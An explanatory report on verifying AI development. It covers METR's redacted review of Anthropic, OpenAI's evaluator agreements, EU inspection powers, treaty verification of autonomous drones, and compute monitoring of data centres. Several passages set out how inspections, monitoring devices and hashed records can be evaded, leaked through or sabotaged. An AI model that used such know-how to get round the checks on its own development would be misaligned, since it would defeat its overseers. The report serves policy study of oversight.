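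METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It found no bottleneck likely to stop progress within a year, but it was not confident, because its understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An inspector with less access might have settled on one of the earlier views without knowing it was mistaken.

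METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know that important evidence is missing but can't check the reasoning.

METR could also compare the company's public and private statements. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In its review of that report, METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed their early warning threshold.

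These reviews roughly match the lower two assurance levels. The document review mostly trusted the company's account, while the longer assessment drew on some of the records and interviews that AAL-2 requires. Neither was designed to catch a company hiding something. METR does not accept payment for its work, but NDTV notes that AI companies give it access and free use of their models, and a company that dislikes a finding can decline to invite it back.

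### What other companies and governments have agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of the pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, may speak only to certain people and have no mandate to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also regard the terms as a retreat. OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and says it is trying to balance deep access against security and confidentiality.

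Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask them to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours but weakens interviews as a way to expose what the company wants to hide. As a partial remedy, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement.

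More companies have promised to hire auditors. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), from Brazil, adds that the companies will coordinate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, and stressed the need for auditing standards.

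The White House's wording, as CNA quotes it, sets a date for hiring an auditor but does not specify what the auditor may see, so access could range from AAL-1 to something much stronger. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, because an auditor may expect a favourable report to bring more work. They want auditors not to be paid directly by the companies they audit.

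Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model if the documents it has requested are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through a programming interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

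Article 92 is broad enough to cover more than black-box tests, although it does not mention weights or fine-tuning, and companies may dispute how far "technical means" extends. But the company gets notice, because the Commission has to state its reasons and set a deadline for providing access, and the article gives it no right to arrive unannounced. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover the inspection of a military drone.

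### The case for secrecy

Companies and armed forces have good reasons to limit access. Brundage and colleagues describe what arms-control scholars call the transparency-security trade-off, in which disclosing the information that would reassure an outsider would often harm the inspected party.

Under an arms agreement, inspectors must see enough to detect cheating in time, but not so much that the inspected state becomes vulnerable. Better monitoring makes cheating easier to detect but also makes it harder to protect the state. If detecting cheating requires more access than a state can safely give, no inspection regime will satisfy both sides, even if both would like to keep the agreement.

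The conflict between access and secrecy is worse for software. An inspector can count missiles without learning how they work, but the best evidence of what a program can do is the program itself. An inspector who studies a drone's target recognition may learn which camouflage would fool it. Software is also easy to copy, so a leak can give a rival the whole capability.

Anthropic made a related argument about METR's assessment. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

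The argument is reasonable but convenient for the company, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the redacted material would help a competitor. It applies to publishing the evidence, not to showing it to an inspector. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all, and suggests that the US Congress should demand the full version.

### Showing less while proving enough

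The simplest way to protect a company's secrets is to have inspectors work in a closed room on its premises, use monitored computers, and take away only their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues compare this with company mergers, in which a "clean team" reads a competitor's confidential files and stays out of any decision where that knowledge would create a conflict. A closed room works well for protecting model weights, which no one can memorise, but less well for a clever training method, which an expert may remember after reading a single page.

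A company can also divide the information among auditors or disclose only part of it. Each auditor can examine a different part of a system, so that none of them knows the whole. The public can read a summary while a regulator receives the full report. An AI model could also paraphrase sensitive documents and leave out the secret details, although the inspector would then have to trust the paraphrase. With any partial disclosure, readers have to trust whoever saw the rest. An outsider can at least check what the company cut, as in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic supplied an unredacted copy.

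Privacy-preserving computation reduces the need for trust. In a trusted execution environment, an evaluator can test a model without seeing its weights, and the developer doesn't see the test questions. OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but Brundage and colleagues note that the trials covered only small models not in commercial use. They also suggest data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. A diode could continuously send out a small, agreed signal that a data centre is still running an audited model and not training a new one, and nobody could use it to send commands back in.

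With these methods, an inspector can answer only questions that both sides have agreed on in advance, and cannot follow up on something odd without new negotiations. Interviews and open access to records are much better for following a lead, but they are what the inspected party most wants to restrict.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors, as financial auditors do, draw an unfavourable conclusion when they are refused access without a good justification. That puts pressure on a company that needs a clean report, but it would put less on a military, which can nearly always cite national security as a justification.

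On-site rooms and confidentiality agreements also depend on a court that can punish an auditor who leaks. A court can realistically threaten an auditing firm in the company's own country, but inspectors from a rival state will go home and report to the government that the inspected state is trying to keep its secrets from.

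## Can states verify limits on each other's software?

States have checked limits on each other's weapons for decades, mostly by counting or measuring things that the owner could not quickly change. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had a longer range. The two looked alike in their launch canisters, and the Soviet Union was moving SS-25s into former SS-20 bases, so American inspectors had to make sure that a canister did not hold an SS-20.

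Inspectors used a neutron detector to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s without having to open the canister or learn how the warheads worked. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons that pass through the canister, and the readings differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast this case with AI. Trained experts can check a physical measurement against an objective standard, but methods for examining the inside of an AI model do not yet give results that all experts would accept. Fooling the detector would also have required altering or shielding warheads, which is far harder than uploading a file.

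### A launcher without the software

The same treaty later led to a dispute that was partly about software. In 2016 the United States opened an Aegis Ashore missile-defence base in Deveselu, Romania. The treaty allowed the base's interceptors, but their launcher is closely related to the Mk 41, which also fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from warships. The treaty banned land-based launchers for such missiles, and Russia said the base violated it.

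The US State Department replied in a 2017 fact sheet that the base could not fire cruise missiles because it lacked the necessary software, fire-control hardware and support equipment. Missing hardware is fairly good evidence, and much stronger than missing software, because a visitor could look for the hardware and installing it takes time. Russia did not accept the American assurances.

The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it launched a Tomahawk from a Mk 41 launcher on an island off California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres. The Pentagon said the tested system was not the one in Romania. President Vladimir Putin said the bases in Romania and Poland could also fire Tomahawks after a software change. The launch proved that a land-based Mk 41 can fire a Tomahawk, but not what equipment the Romanian base had.

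Both sides could have avoided the software question by checking for the missiles themselves. In January 2022 the United States offered to discuss a way to confirm that there were no Tomahawks at the two bases, in return for similar access to two Russian bases, according to a document that El País published. The offer had led to no agreement when Russia invaded Ukraine.

The INF Treaty also had a rule that made software less important. If a party had tested one launcher with a banned missile, all launchers of that type counted as banned. A drone treaty could copy this by treating every drone of a type as autonomous once its owner has tested one attacking by itself. The rule would work best for large drones made by a single manufacturer. It would be hard to apply to a module like Underdog, which fits drones from many manufacturers, because it is unclear what would count as a type.

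### Checking the attack instead of the weapon

For drones, Gubrud and Altmann proposed in 2013 that inspectors check whether a human controlled each attack, and leave the drone's software alone. This is after-the-fact verification, and it avoids the problem that an owner can upload a new program once the inspectors have left. Altmann restated the scheme in 2024 with some changes. It relies on "glass boxes", recording devices whose hardware and software are open for everyone to examine. The scheme works roughly as follows:

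1. States register every remotely operated weapon with a treaty organisation, which checks that glass boxes are properly installed on the weapons and at the operators' consoles.
2. The operator and the commander each have a physical key containing an identity code. The weapon will not work without the keys.
3. During an attack, the console records what the operator sees, the commands, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. The recording starts just before the operator selects a target and ends shortly after the order to attack. The state keeps it.
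4. The console's glass box stores a hash of the recording and the time of the order.
5. The weapon records the moment of firing and its own data, and its glass box stores a hash of these. Immediately after the attack, the console sends its hash and time stamp to the weapon's glass box, which shows that the two were in contact. The order must have come before the shot.
6. The treaty organisation collects the hashes during inspections or over a secure link. Anyone who stole them would learn nothing about the attacks.
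7. Months later, the organisation picks some attacks and asks for the original recordings. It hashes each recording again and compares the result with the stored hash.

Altmann expects the delay to be not much longer than a year in most cases. By then the recording should be of little use to an enemy. The organisation could investigate attacks picked at random or ones that look suspicious, such as an attack in which a weapon reacted faster than a person could. An attack would also be suspicious if a swarm split into more independent groups than a realistic number of operators could control.

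The state cannot fake a recording after a complaint, because the organisation already has the hash. It would have to fake each recording during the attack, since it does not know which attacks the organisation will pick.

### What the records can miss

A hash can reveal changes to a recording, but not an attack that nobody recorded. If the weapon's glass box can detect a shot without relying on a signal from the weapon, the organisation could notice a shot with no matching order. But a state could still remove the box or use an unregistered drone. The organisation therefore needs evidence beyond the recordings, and Altmann suggests interviewing witnesses and searching the internet.

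If the organisation had independent evidence of 60 attacks picked at random, it would have about a 95% chance of exposing a state that leaves 5% of its attacks unrecorded. Real evidence would not be random, since people film attacks on cities more often than attacks on trenches. Matching an attack to its record could also be difficult. A side that used a million drones in a year would use one about every 30 seconds, so several records might fit the same explosion. So the hash should also cover the weapon's position, which the state would reveal only if the organisation asked for that record.

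It is even harder to show that the person in the video made the decision. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. A computer could choose the target and tell the operator when to press the button, and the recording might look normal. They would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on a machine's assessment. The operator would have to take a deliberate action to attack, and a separate one to select the target if there was any doubt about it. An investigator could then at least see how long the operator looked at the target, and would have good reason to doubt that someone who approved 40 targets in a minute had judged each one.

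The recording could also be fake. The glass box hashes whatever data the console supplies, so a state could feed it an artificial video of an operator. This was a remote worry in 2013, but AI has since made convincing fake video much easier to produce. A camera that signs its own footage would help if inspectors could confirm that it was filming a real console.

Weapons that are destroyed when they attack also destroy their glass boxes. For these weapons, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station calculate and store both hashes. This gives up the separate record on the weapon, and there is no record of what the drone did after its last transmission. Some Underdog modules can steer a drone for the last 2,000 metres without an operator. At 100 kilometres an hour, that takes 72 seconds, during which the drone could switch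 to another target. Soldiers use such modules largely because jamming cuts the radio link near the target, so the records are likely to stop when they matter most. Altmann says rules for these weapons still need to be worked out.

The scheme is most convincing for large drones that fire missiles, return to base and stay in contact with their operators. Armed forces already routinely record attacks by such drones, and Altmann considers the extra cost negligible. That claim is less plausible for a flying bomb that costs a few hundred dollars, because a tamper-resistant recorder could add a lot to its price.

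Even complete records would not help against a state that saves its autonomous software for a major war, because the organisation might find out a year later, too late to meet Nitze's standard. Gubrud and Altmann consider their measures sufficient for weapons that attack people and non-strategic military targets, but say weapons of strategic importance may need stronger ones.

### Evidence from the battlefield

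Investigators can also look for evidence that does not depend on the attacker's records. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, proposes watching how drones behave and examining those that crash. A reaction faster than any human's suggests autonomy, as does an attack by hundreds of drones that adjust to events together, because people could hardly control so many at once. Drones following preprogrammed routes can look similar, so the adjustment is stronger evidence than the number of drones.

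Drone wrecks may contain flight logs, images and software. If a drone seems to have no way of receiving commands, Kallenborn considers that strong evidence of autonomy. A specialised AI chip is not conclusive, because a drone may use one to recognise or follow a target that a human has chosen.

Investigators had some success examining the wreck of the Russian drone that killed three people in July 2026, but a more careful state would have encrypted the code. Kallenborn notes that military drones may also destroy themselves, and that investigators often lack a known example of the software for comparison.

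Without wreckage or records, an accusation can remain unresolved for years. A UN report alleged in March 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya. The head of Turkey's defence industry agency denied that anyone had used the Kargu-2 in this way, but acknowledged that Turkish systems could have the technology.

Forensics and glass boxes work best together. An attacker can't choose which drones crash in enemy territory, so wrecks provide the independent evidence needed to check whether the glass boxes' records are complete. The records can also show that a human gave the order, which a wreck often cannot.

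### Looking for AI chips

As a simpler check before any attack, Mittelsteadt suggests opening the drone to see whether it contains an AI chip. These chips do many calculations at once, use less precise numbers and access memory faster, so a drone that has to recognise targets quickly may need one. Inspectors would learn less about the drone's secrets this way than by reading its code. If the part that releases the weapon contains no AI chip and has no connection to a part that does, AI probably does not control the release.

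Mittelsteadt presents inspecting drones for specialised AI chips as a "first pass" that shows which ones need a closer look. Ordinary processors can also run AI, only more slowly, and may be fast enough for small drones. The Raspberry Pi computers on some Ukrainian drones would pass such an inspection. This weakens Kallenborn's claim that the absence of an AI chip is strong evidence that a drone can't act autonomously. The claim may hold for a large, fast drone with several sensors, but not for a cheap one that only has to fly into a vehicle.

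Inspectors may not learn much from finding an AI chip either, because drones increasingly use AI for permitted tasks such as navigation. If nearly every drone in a fleet has such a chip, inspectors will have to examine nearly all of them more closely after the first pass.

### The sceptics' case

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" (quoted in Altmann). It also recommended looking for technical means of verification. Altmann largely agrees with the commission about inspections before an attack but disagrees about whether states can check afterwards.

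*Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a *Communications of the ACM* viewpoint by a long-time supporter of a ban, argues that verification would be extremely difficult and costly, partly because an owner can remove a few lines of code before an inspection and put them back afterwards. Autonomy is also a set of features that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and states are likely to hide its use. Blinding lasers, which states banned without inspections, are therefore a poor precedent, because they are fairly easy to define and their use is straightforward to prove.

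Glass boxes partly answer this objection by requiring the attacker to prove human control. They do not help with armed groups or states that refuse to join, and inspecting hundreds of thousands of cheap drones would be expensive even if the recorders cost little. The viewpoint's own solution is to start with the principle that machines should not make life-and-death decisions and settle the difficult cases later. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect several agreements that have no compliance measures, such as the ban on expanding bullets. A ban on autonomous weapons might work the same way, but the temptation to cheat would be much greater because these weapons can offer a real military advantage.

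### From capabilities to computing

Most proposals for agreements on advanced AI would limit or monitor the computing that goes into a model rather than directly check what it can do, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of calculations used in training and verify the limits by tracking AI chips.

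A limit on computing is only a rough substitute for a limit on capability. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, note that inspectors could prove that a model's training stayed below a limit without learning whether the limit achieves its purpose. Their 2025 report covers computing on the scale of thousands of advanced chips working for several months. It divides verification into four tasks:

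- Confirm that declared models and their answers came about as the state claims.
- Confirm that these models, and the data and code behind them, follow the rules.
- Confirm that known data centres do no undeclared work.
- Confirm that there are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could be used for violations.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. The first three columns of the table summarise their description of each layer, and the last gives the most likely backup if that layer fails.

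| Layer | Evidence it provides | Main weakness | What might still reveal the violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Logs of what each chip did | The supplier or owner may have tampered with the chips | Network traffic or power use that does not match the logs |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Someone may compromise the device, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Chip logs, or more power use than the declared work explains |
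| Analog sensors | Power use and similar measurements, compared with samples of declared work run again | Small violations disappear in the margin of error | Chip logs and network taps, which are more precise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Very few people may know, and they may be loyal | Chip logs, taps and sensors, which do not need anyone to talk |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions and admissions | People may lie successfully | Documents, technical records or a whistleblower |
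| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, hacked files and human sources | Other states may not trust the evidence | Inspection of the suspected site |

If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of catching a violation, and the layers failed independently, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. In practice, some layers will fail together. For example, one faulty component could affect several monitoring devices, and a secret data centre would have none.

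Baker and colleagues also point out that a careful violator will exploit whichever of the four tasks inspectors do worst. Suppose inspectors would detect 90% of violations in declared data centres but only 30% of hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will build a hidden one, so the chance of catching it is 30%, and better monitoring of declared sites will not raise that chance.

The layers that rely on people need relatively little preparation, and whistleblower programmes are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states will probably be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. They give no date for that progress, but they see no fundamental obstacle because they outline a plausible solution to every problem they identified.

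### Monitoring a rival's data centre

Both states would want to trust the monitoring devices, but that trust is very hard to establish. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding parts or altering the layout. Cankaya reports in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

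Cankaya's design, a working draft from 2026, does without a shared chip. Each state uses a computer that it trusts, and simple optical parts, which both can inspect, control what information passes between them. The process has five main steps:

1. A tap on the cable into a group of AI servers hashes all traffic. The hashes leave through a glass fibre that splits in two, so the owner sees exactly what the inspector receives.
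2. The owner calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap is not leaking secrets. It keeps the original data.
3. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and sends the request over a link that carries data in only one direction.
4. The owner puts the matching data into an isolated room inside its own data centre. The room has at least three sets of computers, trusted respectively by the owner, the inspector and a third party. Each set runs the declared work again and checks whether it was allowed.
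5. The result leaves the room only if all three agree. If there was no violation, it may consist of little more than the hashes that the inspector picked.

Rerunning the work takes powerful AI chips, which may come from an untrusted maker. A sabotaged chip could return the answer the owner claimed without doing the calculation. To prevent this, a small trusted computer gives the chip the inputs but not the claimed answer, then compares the two answers itself, so the chip can pass only by doing the calculation.

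The inspector's computers could also be programmed to leak secrets by giving mismatched results. Each mismatch blocks a result, which sends one bit of information, such as whether a certain word appears in the data. The two states would therefore agree in advance how many mismatches to tolerate before starting an investigation.

False alarms caused by technical errors are a bigger political problem. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If one check in a million failed this way, five million checks a day would produce about five false alarms. Treating every alarm as cheating would soon destroy the agreement, but ignoring them all would let the other side pass off real violations as errors. The design calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms, and for an agreed procedure that reveals more data step by step until the cause of an alarm is clear.

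The system also needs cameras or guards to make sure nobody adds a cable that bypasses the tap, and sensors for hidden radio or sound signals. Training is harder to monitor than the use of finished models because the chips exchange far more data during training. The earlier design by Cankaya and colleagues covers two of the four tasks: confirming what declared work produced and accounting for known data centres. It does not establish whether the work was legal, and neither design can find an undeclared data centre.

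Cankaya's goal is a system that states could install on existing servers in weeks or months, for less than 10% of the servers' cost and ideally less than 1%. Many of the parts are already on sale, but engineers still have to combine them and test whether the result withstands attack. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty that paused training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down until better tools were available, with inspectors and satellites checking that they stayed off.

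### Restricting research

Limits on computing become less effective as researchers find ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Some proposed agreements would therefore restrict AI research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help check compliance with such restrictions, including search warrants, sting operations, permanent auditors and AI systems that read a company's code.

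Some AI experiments need very little hardware. According to an analysis Scher cites, about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed fewer than eight high-end chips to develop. Eight such chips fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail at a larger scale, so a secret project will eventually need more chips. If inspectors supervise the largest data centres, they can check whether training runs there use unfamiliar methods. This would reveal the results of secret research even if nobody had noticed the research, unless the project also has a large secret data centre.

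Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be most effective for finding secret projects. States could start using both right away, along with interviews and signed statements from several employees that no forbidden research is under way. Scher points to a US programme as a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It gives people who report financial violations 10% to 30% of the money collected, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Most methods of checking what chips are doing need a lot more development before states can use them.

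Automation could make the people-based methods less useful. Leading AI research depends on a few thousand or tens of thousands of people, who can talk, change jobs or attract attention. Once AI systems can do most of the research, a secret project will need hardly anyone except the few people running its data centre. AI companies already report that their models do a growing share of this work.

### Hidden sites and small models

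Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem. If a country has a million advanced chips, inspectors who can account for 99% of them still miss 10,000, which is enough for a project on the scale that Baker and colleagues are trying to detect.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a plan in which states track chip production closely, so that new chips go only to monitored data centres. Unmonitored chips would gradually become less of a problem as they wear out or become obsolete. The plan would also restrict research into distributed training, which would let a project spread its work over many small sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras could reveal a data centre hidden on the seabed, and notes that it is unclear whether anyone could build one big enough to train a leading model.

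These proposals mostly don't cover small models. Nine hours of further training on one chip might give a filtered model knowledge about biological threats. That is about one part in half a million of the computing that 2,000 chips do in three months. Baker and colleagues say their methods could check a rule covering 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily one covering all of it, because breaking the second rule would take only a small amount of computing. Chip features and network taps might detect small-scale use of a leading model, but only at sites that have them. Baker and colleagues also say that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

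### How much time and trust there is

An agreement to pause AI development could also become harder to verify while it is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two rival powers and finds that growth in computing shortens the time to respond to cheating. Suppose a secret project would need 24 months to catch up with the leading models and the other side would notice it after nine, leaving 15 months to react. If twice as much computing let the project finish in 12 months, only three would be left. In one of Gan's examples, both countries have reason to keep the agreement until month 18.9. That figure depends on the assumptions, but states would need either to limit the growth in computing or to keep improving their monitoring.

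Verification research is one of the easier subjects for rivals to work on together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) compares several areas of AI safety and finds that verification mechanisms may be particularly suitable. Chinese and Western researchers published a joint paper on the subject on 24 November 2026. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues draw on past cooperation between the two countries and argue that verification could let them cooperate on more cross-border risks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong calls for independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. Dong also warns that verification cannot completely remove politics, because somebody still has to set the limits and choose who supplies the tests.

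The two governments are discussing much less than this. AP's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed at a summit in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. Afterwards President Donald Trump said that the United States would not slow down and, while it was ahead, did not want to open its AI work to China. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides would discuss how to share methods of testing advanced AI. Sharing test methods would give them a common way to measure models but would not require either side to let the other inspect anything. In mid-November the incident channel was not yet operating, and senior officials still mostly contacted each other directly.
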